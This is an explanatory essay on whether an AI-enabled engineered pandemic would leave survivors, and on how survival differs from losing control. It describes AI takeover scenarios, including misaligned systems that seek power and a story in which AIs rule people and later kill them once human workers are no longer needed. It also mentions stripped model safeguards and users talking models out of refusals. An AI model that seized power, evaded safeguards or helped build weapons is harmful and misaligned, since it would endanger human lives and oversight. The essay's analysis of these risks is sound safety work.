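# Would an AI-enabled catastrophe have to kill everyone? Engineered pandemics, human survival and loss of control

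## What is being claimed, and how to check it

Researchers who study catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence mostly worry that people might use powerful AI to make weapons, or that AI systems might escape human control and act against the people who built them. Both scenarios could involve an engineered pandemic, an outbreak of a disease that someone has deliberately altered. A common reply to the gravest warnings is that even the worst pandemic would not kill everyone.

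That reply usually contains two claims. The survival claim is that some people would live through the attack. The control claim is that humanity would therefore not be permanently defeated.

Suppose a pandemic kills 99 percent of the world's roughly 8 billion people, leaving about 80 million. Suppose also that whoever launched the attack survives, controls the working power stations, factories and weapons, and stops anyone else from rebuilding. Then the survival claim is true but the control claim is false. This can also happen without any deaths. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay, argues that current AI development will likely leave humanity alive and reasonably comfortable, but permanently without a say. The essay relies on a guess that AI systems would care slightly about human welfare and need few of their resources to provide for it, but the future it describes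 is coherent.

### The outcomes

Mass death is the broadest of the terms. Researchers call an event that kills a large share of humanity a global catastrophe, and a common threshold is 10 percent of all people within five years. Collapse means the loss of states, industry and large-scale trade across most of the world while people survive.

Extinction means that no humans are left, or too few to continue the species, but writers set the threshold differently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses the strict biological sense, in which extinction has not happened while one person is still alive, and treats the loss of a population able to reproduce as a separate matter. According to *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?*, by the volunteer group AISafety.info, a forecasting contest called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament counted fewer than 5,000 survivors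 as extinction. That is about one person in 1.6 million. Four thousand survivors would therefore count as extinction under the tournament's definition but not under the strict biological one.

People are disempowered when they are alive but can no longer decide or change how the world is run. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales divides disempowerment into three forms. Domination is illegitimate power to make people do what they otherwise would not. Incapacitation is the loss of the ability to build a decent life, including food, shelter and social ties. Disenfranchisement is humanity's collective loss of influence over where civilisation goes. These forms can occur separately. For example, people could live decently while machines made every large decision, which would leave them disenfranchised but not incapacitated. Bales also links disenfranchisement to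 extinction. Extinction would end human influence, and losing that influence would remove one protection against extinction, since many decisions currently rest with people who want humanity to continue. The most radical forms of disempowerment would require AI systems to become extremely powerful, and Bales considers the case for expecting that speculative.

An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects, a definition that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) sorts such catastrophes into four classes, only one of which is extinction. In the other three, humanity never reaches an advanced stage of technology (permanent stagnation), reaches it in an irreparably flawed form, or reaches it in good shape and ruins its prospects later. A collapse from which humanity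 never recovers counts as permanent stagnation, even though some people survive throughout.

Two questions separate these outcomes: are people alive, and can they still shape events?

| Outcome | Are people alive? | Can they still shape events? | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass death, institutions intact | Yes, though many have died | Yes | No |
| Collapse with recovery | Yes | Locally at first, more widely later | No |
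| Collapse without recovery | Yes | Only locally, for good | Yes, if most future prospects are gone |
| Temporary disempowerment | Yes | Not now, but they can regain influence | No |
| Permanent disempowerment | Yes, perhaps in great numbers | No | Yes, if most future prospects are gone |
| Extinction | No | No | Yes |

Much of the table depends on whether an outcome is permanent, which is also the hardest thing to establish. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a society's failure to recover by some date shows only that the disruption has lasted a long time. Anyone who calls a collapse irreversible needs to explain why rebuilding would stay out of reach. Anyone who claims that disempowerment is permanent needs to explain why it couldn't be reversed, since people regularly delegate decisions and take them back.

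Humans can also lose control without anyone else gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that AI can disrupt things people depend on, such as a reliable food supply, so much that humans lose control of them, even if no AI system takes over. A world that has collapsed and has no ruler fails the second question in the table, as does one subjugated by a very capable ruler, but the survivors' prospects differ greatly between the two.

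Public argument blurs most of these distinctions. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* noted in September 2026, "doom" can mean extinction, the collapse of civilisation or the loss of control over society, so two people who give the same probability of doom may be forecasting different things. A 2023 survey of AI researchers asked for the probability of human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", in a question reproduced in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). We can't tell from the answers how much of that probability respondents assigned to extinction. U.S. law separates the outcomes more clearly. Since 2022, the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security* has limited "existential risk" to outcomes that would result in human extinction and used "global catastrophic risk" for serious global setbacks to civilisation.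 An official could therefore find no existential risk in the statutory sense without ruling out permanent disempowerment.

### Who acts, and what they want

In *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), AI researcher Andrew Critch and mathematician Jacob Tsimerman sort the ways AI could lead to the deaths of all or almost all humans, which they call omnicide. They class an omnicide as unintentional if nobody intended to kill, and otherwise sort it by who did: states, institutions, individuals, or AI systems themselves. A scenario that fits several categories goes into the earliest one on the list.

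The paper illustrates each category with a story. In the unintentional case, machines become the main producers, consumers and voters, solar panels replace farmland, and people starve because they can no longer outbid machines for land. In the story about states, governments write their red lines into automated defences, and a border violation escalates into a world war that leaders can no longer stop. In the story about an institution, a robotics company at war with governments releases a biological weapon and holds back a vaccine to protect its staff and bargain for their safety. The bargaining fails and most people die. In the story about individuals, a few people who want humanity gone have AI systems to help them.

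The story about AI systems bears most directly on the survival claim. In it, two AI systems seize control, a sizeable minority of people side with them, and a war kills a large part of humanity. The survivors live pleasantly under AI rule, and for a while humanity seems to have survived. Once the systems have built an economy that runs without human workers, they kill the remaining people.

Critch and Tsimerman attach no probabilities to these stories. The stories show that responsibility can lie with very different parties, or with no one in particular. The scheme needs care because "all or almost all" covers both extinction and the survival of some people. It also counts an omnicide as intentional if the killers meant to kill only some people and the killing then spread, by analogy with the legal doctrine of transferred intent. A company that wanted leverage and a sect that wanted an empty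 planet are therefore both classed as intentional killers.

For judging the survival claim it helps to sort actors by aim, because the aim fixes how many deaths the actor needs.

A group that wants to kill everyone fails if 80 million people survive, or even 80,000. Every island, mine and research station where people might survive makes its plan harder to carry out.

A group that wants to survive and rule only needs to ensure that nobody left can challenge it. That might take billions of deaths, or very few if it can disarm everyone instead. It also has reason to limit the killing, since it must protect its own members and may need other people's labour. In a comment on YonatanK's *$500 bounty for engagement on asymmetric AI risk* (2025), Mitchell Porter calls such people egoists and distinguishes them from nihilists, who want the world destroyed. His example is Vernor Vinge's novel *The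 Peace War*, in which plagues kill most of humanity and a ruling clique keeps advanced technology to itself. YonatanK objects that the two types overlap, because somebody who kills "for the environment" may also want a pleasant environment to live in. That seems right about motives, but whether the killers intend to survive matters more for estimating the number of deaths.

A state at war needs its enemy to surrender. Porter doubts that the leaders of a great power would exterminate the rest of humanity even if they could, and thinks they would be more likely to strip other countries of high technology for good. This is one commenter's judgement of those leaders' character, and the automated war in Critch and Tsimerman's story illustrates how a state can cause far more deaths than it intended. But if Porter is right, billions of people could survive and still be permanently powerless.

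A misaligned AI is a system whose goals differ from those its developers intended. If such systems gain effectively all power, the result is an AI takeover. They would not have to hate people to do this. Bales sets out the usual reasoning: money, computing power and control of technology are useful for almost any goal, so a system that pursues a goal may try to acquire them, and people may be in the way. Bales himself doubts that AI systems will seek power insatiably. If one did, it would need to kill only as many people as it took to end human interference, which could be anywhere from none to all. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* describes forecasters who say that an AI might leave remote populations alone because they pose no threat. AISafety.info replies that these people would still have to live with whatever the AI did to the planet next.

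So an attack that leaves 80 million survivors can be a failure or a success. Inferring that the survivors are safe is most plausible when the attackers want everyone dead and die along with their victims. Nobody then holds power over the survivors, and the remaining question is whether they can rebuild. The inference is much weaker when the attacker is still functioning and monitoring them.

### Two meanings of "asymmetric"

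Writers on these subjects use "asymmetric risk" in two ways. Usually they mean that a few people or systems can kill very many others, because attack now takes far fewer resources than defence. YonatanK uses the phrase for an outcome in which a few people who control an obedient AI survive and nearly everyone else dies, and argues that most people would have good reason to call that existential. An attack by people who want to die with everyone else is asymmetric only in the first sense. When an argument about "asymmetric AI risk" makes no progress, it can help to ask whether the attackers are supposed to survive.

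### The arithmetic of an epidemic

Estimating how many people would survive a pandemic requires three terms. The attack rate is the fraction of a population that catches the disease. The infection fatality rate is the fraction of infected people who die of it. The reproduction number, which epidemiologists usually use to express how readily a disease spreads, is the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows while this number is above one and shrinks when it falls below one. The number is not fixed for a given disease, because people can lower it by keeping apart.

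If N is the population, a the share infected and f the share of the infected who die, then:

survivors = N × (1 − a × f)

If 80 percent of 8 billion people are infected (a) and half of those infected die (f), 3.2 billion people die and 4.8 billion live. A disease that infected everyone and killed 99 percent of them would leave 80 million survivors, as in the earlier example. For fewer than 5,000 people to survive, a × f has to exceed 99.9999 percent, so a and f must each exceed that figure. Transmission matters here mainly because it affects a.

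The formula counts only deaths from the disease, so famine and the breakdown of medical care would push the toll above its estimate. It also uses a single average for the whole world, although some places would be hit much later than others, or perhaps not at all.

### The order of the checks

A claim about survival or defeat becomes easier to judge when the questions come in this order:

1. Who acts, what do they want, and how much does AI add to their chance of success? The last part is called uplift, measured against the resources they had without it.
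2. How many people would live? This depends on the arithmetic above and on refuges, places such as islands where a population could be cut off from the disaster and live on.
3. Would the survivors recover? They need at least a minimum viable population, the smallest group that can be expected to persist over many generations, and they need much more than that to rebuild industry.
4. What would make humanity no longer a threat, in the sense that it could not stop, reverse or compete with whoever holds power, now or later?
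5. If an AI holds power, can it do without human workers?
6. What happens to people after a takeover?
7. How likely is each outcome?
8. How much does the difference between mass death and extinction matter?

The most common mistake is to answer the second question and treat the fourth as settled. Sienicki and Sienicki's definition of existential catastrophe helps show the size of this error. It covers three endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. These can overlap, so the chance of at least one is no smaller than the largest of the three chances and no larger than their sum. Suppose, using invented figures, that after a certain kind of attack the chance of extinction is 1 percent, of irreversible collapse 3 percent, and of permanent disempowerment 10 percent. The chance of an existential catastrophe is then between 10 and 14 percent, so an estimate that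 counted only extinction would be at least ten times too low. These figures leave out the further possibility that people lose control gradually, without an attack.

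## What AI changes for a small group that wants to kill many people

Killing a very large number of people takes both the wish to do it and the ability. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that such attacks have been rare in large part because people who wanted to commit them lacked the ability. He writes that a disturbed loner can carry out a shooting but probably can't build a nuclear weapon or start a plague.

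Amodei also thinks that people who want to kill many others seldom have the ability to do it. Anyone who can make a biological weapon today has probably spent years in training and has a career to lose, and few such people want to kill strangers. Powerful AI could give an untrained person with a grudge the skills of someone with a doctorate. He worries less about a chatbot revealing a secret fact than about it guiding an ordinary person through a long procedure over weeks or months and helping to fix each failure.

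The AI in this argument does what its user asks, so this is a case of small-group misuse, not AI takeover. The argument depends on how many people would attempt mass killing if they could and on how much AI really helps them, and each needs to be checked separately.

### A cult that wanted an apocalypse

Writers on both sides cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult founded in 1987. In his talk *ASI existential risk* (2025), Michael Nielsen says that by the mid-1990s the cult had more than 10,000 recruits, many of them educated and some with scientific training. Its leaders first predicted a war that would destroy most of humanity but spare their own members. After failing to gain political power in 1990, they began trying to cause the catastrophe themselves. They expected to survive it, so in Mitchell Porter's terms they were closer to egoists than to nihilists.

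The cult killed far fewer people than it intended. Its best-known attack, with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killed 14 people. Nielsen says that all its attacks together killed dozens and affected thousands. Yet Nielsen quotes the historian Charles Townshend as saying that police found the cult had enough sarin to kill over four million people. That figure presumably assumes that every dose reaches a victim, which no real attack would achieve, but it is still vastly larger than the number of people the cult killed.

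In Transformer's early 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, blames the low toll of Aum's attack on poor planning. Today's AI systems are already good at some kinds of logistics, so they might have helped with that planning. Nielsen thinks Aum was unusually competent for a group with apocalyptic aims, and fears that AI could greatly increase the "supply of apocalyptic competence". A sceptic could reply that knowledge may not have been the main thing Aum lacked, since it failed despite having trained staff, several weapons programmes and years to work on them.

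Sarin does not pass from person to person, so the subway attack is weak evidence about how an attack with a contagious agent would go. Amodei points out that none of the skilled attackers he discusses, including Aum, used a contagious agent, and he thinks they could not have made or obtained one.

### Trained biologists who do not attack

Transformer reports that the United States alone awards nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences. Yet the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, the 2001 anthrax letters, killed five people. Steph Batalis, a research fellow at Georgetown University, concludes that people with the skills for such an attack don't necessarily want to carry one out. If that holds generally, giving more people the skills might lead to very few additional attacks.

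This record fits Amodei's account about as well as it fits the sceptics'. He says highly trained people rarely want to kill at random, so he too would expect few attacks by biologists. He and the sceptics disagree about people without that training, and decades of restraint among people with doctorates are weak evidence of how those people would behave.

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Luca Righetti (2025), a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, estimates the risk that an individual or very small group will start an epidemic with a virus. He considers how many people could make such a virus without being stopped, what share of them would try in a given year, how often an attempt would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would then die. He estimates that about 89,000 people could do it now, and that AI that coached users through both the laboratory work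 and the planning would raise that number to about 981,000. For every group he considers, he puts the share who would try at well under one in a million a year. Even so, he estimates that such AI would raise the annual chance of an epidemic caused this way from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent.

Amodei suspects that the wish to kill is more common among people without biology training, whereas Righetti assumes that biology PhDs are at least five times as likely as less trained people to attempt a virus, even once AI has made it easier for the others. If Righetti gave everyone the biologists' rate and kept his other figures the same, his estimate for a world with AI coaching would be several times higher. Neither has good data because, as Batalis notes, there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history. Righetti's 90 percent range for the world with AI coaching is 0.15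 to 13 percent a year. Six subject experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed his model gave somewhat lower figures, with a median rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent.

Amodei says the sceptics' best objection to his view is that violent loners may find biological weapons unappealing, since the attacker might catch the disease, can't easily choose the victims and has to work on the attack for months. He would bet against attacks starting as soon as they become possible. But he doesn't want to rely on this objection, because even a very rare motive needs to occur only once, and ideologically motivated terrorists have shown plenty of patience, as the September 11 hijackers did.

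### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Biology is one example of a more general worry. In a 2019 paper, Nick Bostrom set out the vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that if technological development continues, humanity will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition" (quoted and discussed in Nielsen, 2023, *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*).

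Bostrom's "semi-anarchic default condition" has three parts. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. The world has no dependable way to solve problems that need all countries to cooperate. And people's motives vary so much that a few actors, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. To show how these conditions could combine, he imagines a world in which nuclear weapons turned out to be easy to make. He thinks humanity was lucky that they were hard to make, because nothing about physics guaranteed this in advance.

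Bostrom defines devastation as any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts longer than a decade. With 8 billion people, 15 percent is 1.2 billion deaths. The hypothesis could therefore be true even if no technology could ever kill everyone. Nielsen's informal summary, in which intelligent species "wipe themselves out", is a much stronger claim than Bostrom's.

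Nobody has shown that the hypothesis is true. Nielsen considers it an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also describes a rough opposite, the friendly world hypothesis, in which such capabilities are unlikely to appear even if governance stays as weak as it is. Bostrom doesn't say when the dangerous capabilities would appear, so the world's survival so far is only weak evidence against his hypothesis.

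### Nielsen's objections and replies

In his 2025 talk, Nielsen applies the hypothesis to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at virtually any mental task and can act in the physical world. He imagines a member of an apocalyptic cult asking such a system to help make and release a virus, then considers how a sceptic would respond.

Developers can train their AI systems to refuse dangerous requests, but this doesn't protect anyone from another developer's model. Nielsen argues that many people will want systems without such limits. Armed forces and many open-source developers are unlikely to accept an AI that withholds dangerous truths. Safeguards can also be removed cheaply from a model whose files are public, as the biologist Kevin Esvelt found.

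Nielsen concedes that nobody knows whether such a virus is biologically possible, but he thinks there is a considerable chance that it is. He adds that a death rate of "only" 50, 90 or 99 percent would be little comfort, because failing infrastructure and war would threaten the survivors.

Nielsen thinks it was reasonable to object that early chatbots added nothing to what was already in the scientific literature. But outstanding scientists also spend much of their time combining published knowledge, and AI systems are getting better at this. Anyone who expects AI to become extremely capable therefore has to rely on its guardrails for protection, not on its incompetence. Nielsen answers the objection that nobody really wants the world to end by citing Aum Shinrikyo and a long history of less competent groups.

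The sceptical argument Nielsen takes most seriously is that society will cope by other means. On this view, governments can control equipment, require screening of orders for genetic material and send the police after suspicious groups, and they will have advanced AI to help them. Nielsen agrees that responding to problems as they appear has worked for thousands of innovations and will keep working for a while. But if AI compresses decades of discovery into a short time, he argues, institutions may not see the danger before it arrives. He gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, an explosives expert who told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

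This last exchange depends on whether defences improve as fast as the means of attack, and Nielsen doesn't show that they won't. The atomic bomb surprised an expert, but building it also took a huge state programme, and Nielsen expects AI to lower that barrier. His argument is about a future superintelligence, so tests of today's chatbots can only partly confirm or refute it.

### What the experiments have found

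The largest test so far of whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off. For eight weeks the participants worked without a teacher on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

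The researchers' main measure was the share of people who completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

With so few successes, the trial couldn't distinguish between no effect and a fairly large one. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In an analysis they added after the trial, they pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. These data are compatible with AI slightly lowering the success rate, leaving it unchanged, or more than doubling it.

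Other results suggest a modest benefit. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it, and the group with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. But people who used the models more did no better at growing cells than people who used them less, and the groups with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

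The help looks much larger for tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding exercises from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, which appears to be a ratio of odds, since accuracy itself rose a little more than threefold. A review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), also finds that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical laboratory work. That makes sense if much of the difficulty of laboratory work lies in handling equipment and noticing when something has gone wrong.

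The trial's results are dated, because its participants mostly used models from the first half of 2025 and developers have released much stronger ones since. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and people are likely to get better at it. The organisers also supplied a working laboratory and all the materials, so the trial didn't test whether AI would help someone set up a laboratory and obtain materials alone. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

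The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes a newer trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan with help from either the company's own model, Beam, or a competitor's model, Kimi K3. The company concluded in November 2026 that neither gave material help. This is limited evidence, because the sample was small, one result was far from the others, and nobody did any laboratory work. Everyone in the comparison also had an AI model, so the trial can't show how they would have done without one.

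All three experiments studied novices. Most of the biosecurity experts Transformer interviewed were more worried about skilled people, such as a disgruntled virology researcher whom AI makes faster. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using its Claude models in ways that "could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, 2026). What the scientists intended is unclear from this wording, but they were trained people, and no trial of novices would show how much AI helped them.

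### Where developers have set their thresholds

AI companies can't wait for conclusive trials, so they set thresholds in advance and add safeguards when a model seems to be getting close to one. In mid-2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections called AI Safety Level 3. Amodei explains that the company's measurements suggested models might be "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. Opus 4 was among the models used by participants in Hong and colleagues' study. The study's interval is consistent with a doubling on a typical task but not a tripling, although Anthropic and Hong's team measured different things.

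OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that its GPT-5.2 model was "on the cusp" of helping novices cause severe biological harm, according to Transformer. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it kept the Level 3 protections and judged that the model didn't need the next level. It also admitted that it wasn't sure how uplift in tests translates into uplift in the real world. These decisions are precautions against a danger the companies can't rule out, and they don't show that the danger exists.

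Anthropic has since worked with a higher threshold, CB-2, for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. The contents of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) list an update to the threshold for such weapons. In November 2026 the company released Claude Mythos 5.2 and decided that the model had not crossed CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi agrees with that decision but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what result would have changed it. In one of the exercises he describes, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have completed their task in 16 hours without the model, but graders gave no team's report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Without a stated cut-off, it is hard to know how the company weighed these two results.

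*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked on that model by about 85 percent, because it had been stopping too many harmless ones. It continued to block work with obvious dangerous uses, such as virology. By November the public version of the newest model, Fable 5.2, still blocked most biology research tasks and passed them to an older model, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). Organisations that want the less restricted version must apply through a verification programme.

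### What forecasters expect, and of what size

Capability tests and company thresholds don't measure how likely an attack is. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people who had done very well in forecasting contests to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent, and at 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

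Most participants didn't expect AI to do this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done it by April 2025. This doesn't show that the risk has quintupled. When the experts gave their figure, many of them probably assumed that an AI with such a test score would also provide real help in the laboratory, and the Cambridge trial later found little such help.

A follow-up survey supports this reading. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters and experts to predict the trial's outcome. The median prediction was that 27 percent of the people with AI would finish the core tasks, but 5.2 percent did. After learning this, respondents lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. They said they would raise it to 0.7 percent if a future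 trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. These estimates include accidents, such as laboratory leaks, so the chance of an outbreak from a deliberate attack must be smaller.

Small annual risks add up. If the annual risk stayed at 0.3 percent for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3 percent. At 1.5 percent a year, it would be about 14 percent.

Being able to cause a pandemic does not imply being able to cause extinction, though people in this debate often confuse the two. The severity measures in this section's sources differ widely, and the table compares them for a world of 8 billion people.

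| Who | What they are describing | Deaths | Share of humanity killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Human-caused epidemic | More than 100,000 | At least 1 in 80,000 |
| Righetti | Epidemic started by a lone attacker | 2.5 million (range 0.1 to 10 million) | About 1 in 3,200 |
| Bostrom | Devastation of civilisation, measured by deaths | At least 1.2 billion | At least 15 percent |
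| Nielsen | "Recipe for ruin", at its lower limit | More than 7.2 billion | More than 90 percent |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Extinction | All but fewer than 5,000 people | More than 99.9999 percent |

Even the top of Righetti's range, 10 million deaths, is about one person in 800 worldwide. Amodei writes of casualties "potentially in the millions or more", which is reason enough for strict safeguards but is not a forecast of extinction. Nielsen says he uses "xrisk", short for existential risk, for events that kill hundreds of millions as well as for those that kill everyone. That shorthand is reasonable when discussing danger in general, but it misleads when someone uses a probability from the first row of the table as evidence about the last.

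The forecasts don't rule out something worse. A threshold of 100,000 deaths includes any larger catastrophe, and Righetti's estimate of deaths leaves out attacks by states. Amodei and Nielsen both mention organisms that nobody has made but that might threaten much of life on Earth. Amodei acknowledges substantial scientific uncertainty about whether anyone could create them and what they would do. Anyone who claims that a small group could cause extinction needs a separate argument that an attack could go far beyond a large epidemic and leave almost no survivors.

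### What defences do

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked experts how much safeguards would help if AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make a known virus. AI companies would have to keep their most capable models' files private and stop users from tricking the models into helping. Companies that make synthetic genetic material would have to check their customers and orders. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25 percent without these measures and 0.4 percent with them. The baseline was again 0.3 percent, so the experts thought the measures would remove most of the added risk.

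These defences mainly reduce the chance that an attack happens. A model that refuses to help a novice doesn't make them any more capable. Since users can sometimes talk a model out of refusing, Anthropic also runs classifiers, separate programs that detect and block weapons-related answers. Amodei says that on some models they account for close to 5 percent of the cost of answering users, and he worries that competitors could save money by leaving them out. Classifiers also give no protection when they are off, as Anthropic's were for 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

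Screening orders works whether or not the customer used AI, and whichever model they used. That is useful because an AI company's safeguards don't cover models that other people can download and alter. No American rule required such screening when Transformer published its article in early 2026. In that article, Manheim argued that most measures that would reduce biological risk have nothing to do with AI.

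Other defences mainly limit the harm an attack does. Disease surveillance can find an outbreak while few people are infected. Protective equipment and cleaner air lower the share of people who catch the disease, and treatments lower the share of patients who die. These are the two quantities in the survival formula from the previous section. Vaccines can lower both if they arrive in time.

If infections double every four days, detecting the outbreak twelve days earlier would mean starting the response with one eighth as many infected people. That could prevent most of the deaths if the response brings the reproduction number below one. Otherwise, the outbreak keeps growing and responders have gained only twelve days.

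The two kinds of defence also affect each other. Good surveillance reduces the number of epidemics as well as their size, because it helps health officials stop outbreaks early. An attacker who expects a quick response also has less reason to try. Screening can limit the damage from an attack if it leaves attackers with only less dangerous options.

Amodei expects less from responding to an attack than from preventing one, and he puts prevention first until technology shifts the balance. A disease spreads by itself, while detection and vaccination require many people to organise quickly, and he thinks much of the harm would usually happen before they could. Response still matters a great deal to the survival claim, because how many people live depends on what they can do once prevention has failed.

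## How many people a pandemic would leave alive

In the survival formula given earlier, multiplying the share of people infected by the share of the infected who die gives the overall mortality, the fraction of humanity that the disease kills. With about 8.2 billion people alive, even very high mortality leaves many survivors.

| Overall mortality | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1 billion |
| 90% | 820 million |
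| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.999% | 82,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |
| 99.99994% | about 4,900 |

Each extra nine divides the number of survivors by ten. Only the last row falls below the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's extinction threshold of 5,000 survivors.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, points out in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a pathogen with a lethality of 99.99 percent would leave more than 800,000 people alive. That is correct if everybody catches the disease, and the number would be higher if anyone escaped infection. But the 99.99 percent is hypothetical, and a lethality of 99.99999 percent would leave only 820 survivors. Anyone who expects many survivors needs a reason to think that mortality would stay below such levels.

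### The people who never meet the disease

One such reason is that a disease can't kill people it never reaches. If N is the population and u is the share who are never exposed, then whatever the lethality:

survivors ≥ N × u

If 0.1 percent of the world's people are never exposed, at least 8.2 million survive, roughly the population of New York City. If everyone else catches the disease and 99 percent of them die, about 90 million people survive in total. If 99.99 percent of them die, about 9 million survive, and if all of them die, the 8.2 million remain. Once a disease kills nearly everyone it infects, making it deadlier hardly changes the total, which depends almost entirely on how many people were never exposed. The number of survivors could fall below 5,000 only if fewer than 5,000 people worldwide avoided exposure.

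This minimum applies only to people who are never exposed, so u excludes anyone who hides for a year and then catches the disease. Like the earlier formula, the minimum leaves out deaths from famine or war.

How large might u be? Epidemics often end before everyone has caught the disease, because infected people run out of others to infect. In the simplest textbook model, where everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, the share who are eventually infected, a, satisfies

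1 − a = e^(−R × a)

where R is the reproduction number at the start of the outbreak. If each early case infects three others, a comes out at about 94 percent. The remaining 6 percent, about 490 million people, escape infection by luck, without hiding or changing their behaviour at all.

That figure shouldn't be taken as a forecast. The share who escape infection shrinks quickly as R rises. The model also assumes that people meet fewer potential carriers as the epidemic runs its course. This makes sense when most patients recover, because immune people then make up a growing share of everyone's contacts. But if a disease kills most of its victims and the remaining people gather together, they may meet each other as often as before, and fewer will escape. On the other hand, the model ignores that people live in separate places and try to avoid infection, both of which should leave more of them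 alive.

### Why some people would be expected to live

Vermeer's team began from the view that humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed for AI to wipe out. Dispersal matters because a disease that passes between people needs infected people to carry it to new places. People live on remote islands and in deserts, mountains and polar settlements, and some of these places get few visitors. An outbreak that infects nearly everyone in a large city may take a long time to reach them, or may die out first.

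People also change their behaviour, because the deadlier a disease looks, the more reason they have to close borders, leave cities or stay at home. Vermeer expects that some communities would "inevitably isolate themselves" if a pandemic threatened the whole species. "Inevitably" may be too strong, because a community would have to learn of the danger in time and then feed itself without outside supplies. But many thousands of communities would make the decision separately, and it would be surprising if none succeeded.

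Even people who are exposed respond differently, depending on their genes, age, general health and past infections. About 1% of people of northern European descent, for example, inherit two copies of a gene variant that makes them highly resistant to the most common strains of HIV. Similar resistance might not exist against a new disease, but even if only one person in 100,000 could survive infection, 82,000 people would live through a pandemic that reached everyone.

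Vaccines, treatments and protective equipment would increase the number of survivors. A vaccine could prevent extinction without reaching the whole world. Protecting only one percent of humanity would be a terrible result for public health, but it would save 82 million people.

For a disease to kill everyone, each of these protections has to fail almost everywhere. But we can't simply multiply their chances of failing together, because the failures aren't independent. Late detection would weaken several protections at once, because people can't isolate themselves from a disease they don't know about, and laboratories can't start work on a vaccine for it. A breakdown of trade would make it harder both to distribute medicine and to stay in isolation. So the protections are good evidence that extinction would be difficult, but we can't use them to calculate a reliable probability.

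### What past plagues show

Many people find history the most convincing reason to expect survivors. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 percent of the world's population. After Europeans reached the Americas, imported diseases, together with war, enslavement and hunger, killed about 90 percent of the indigenous population over roughly a century, one of the worst losses on record. The same proportional loss today would leave 820 million people alive.

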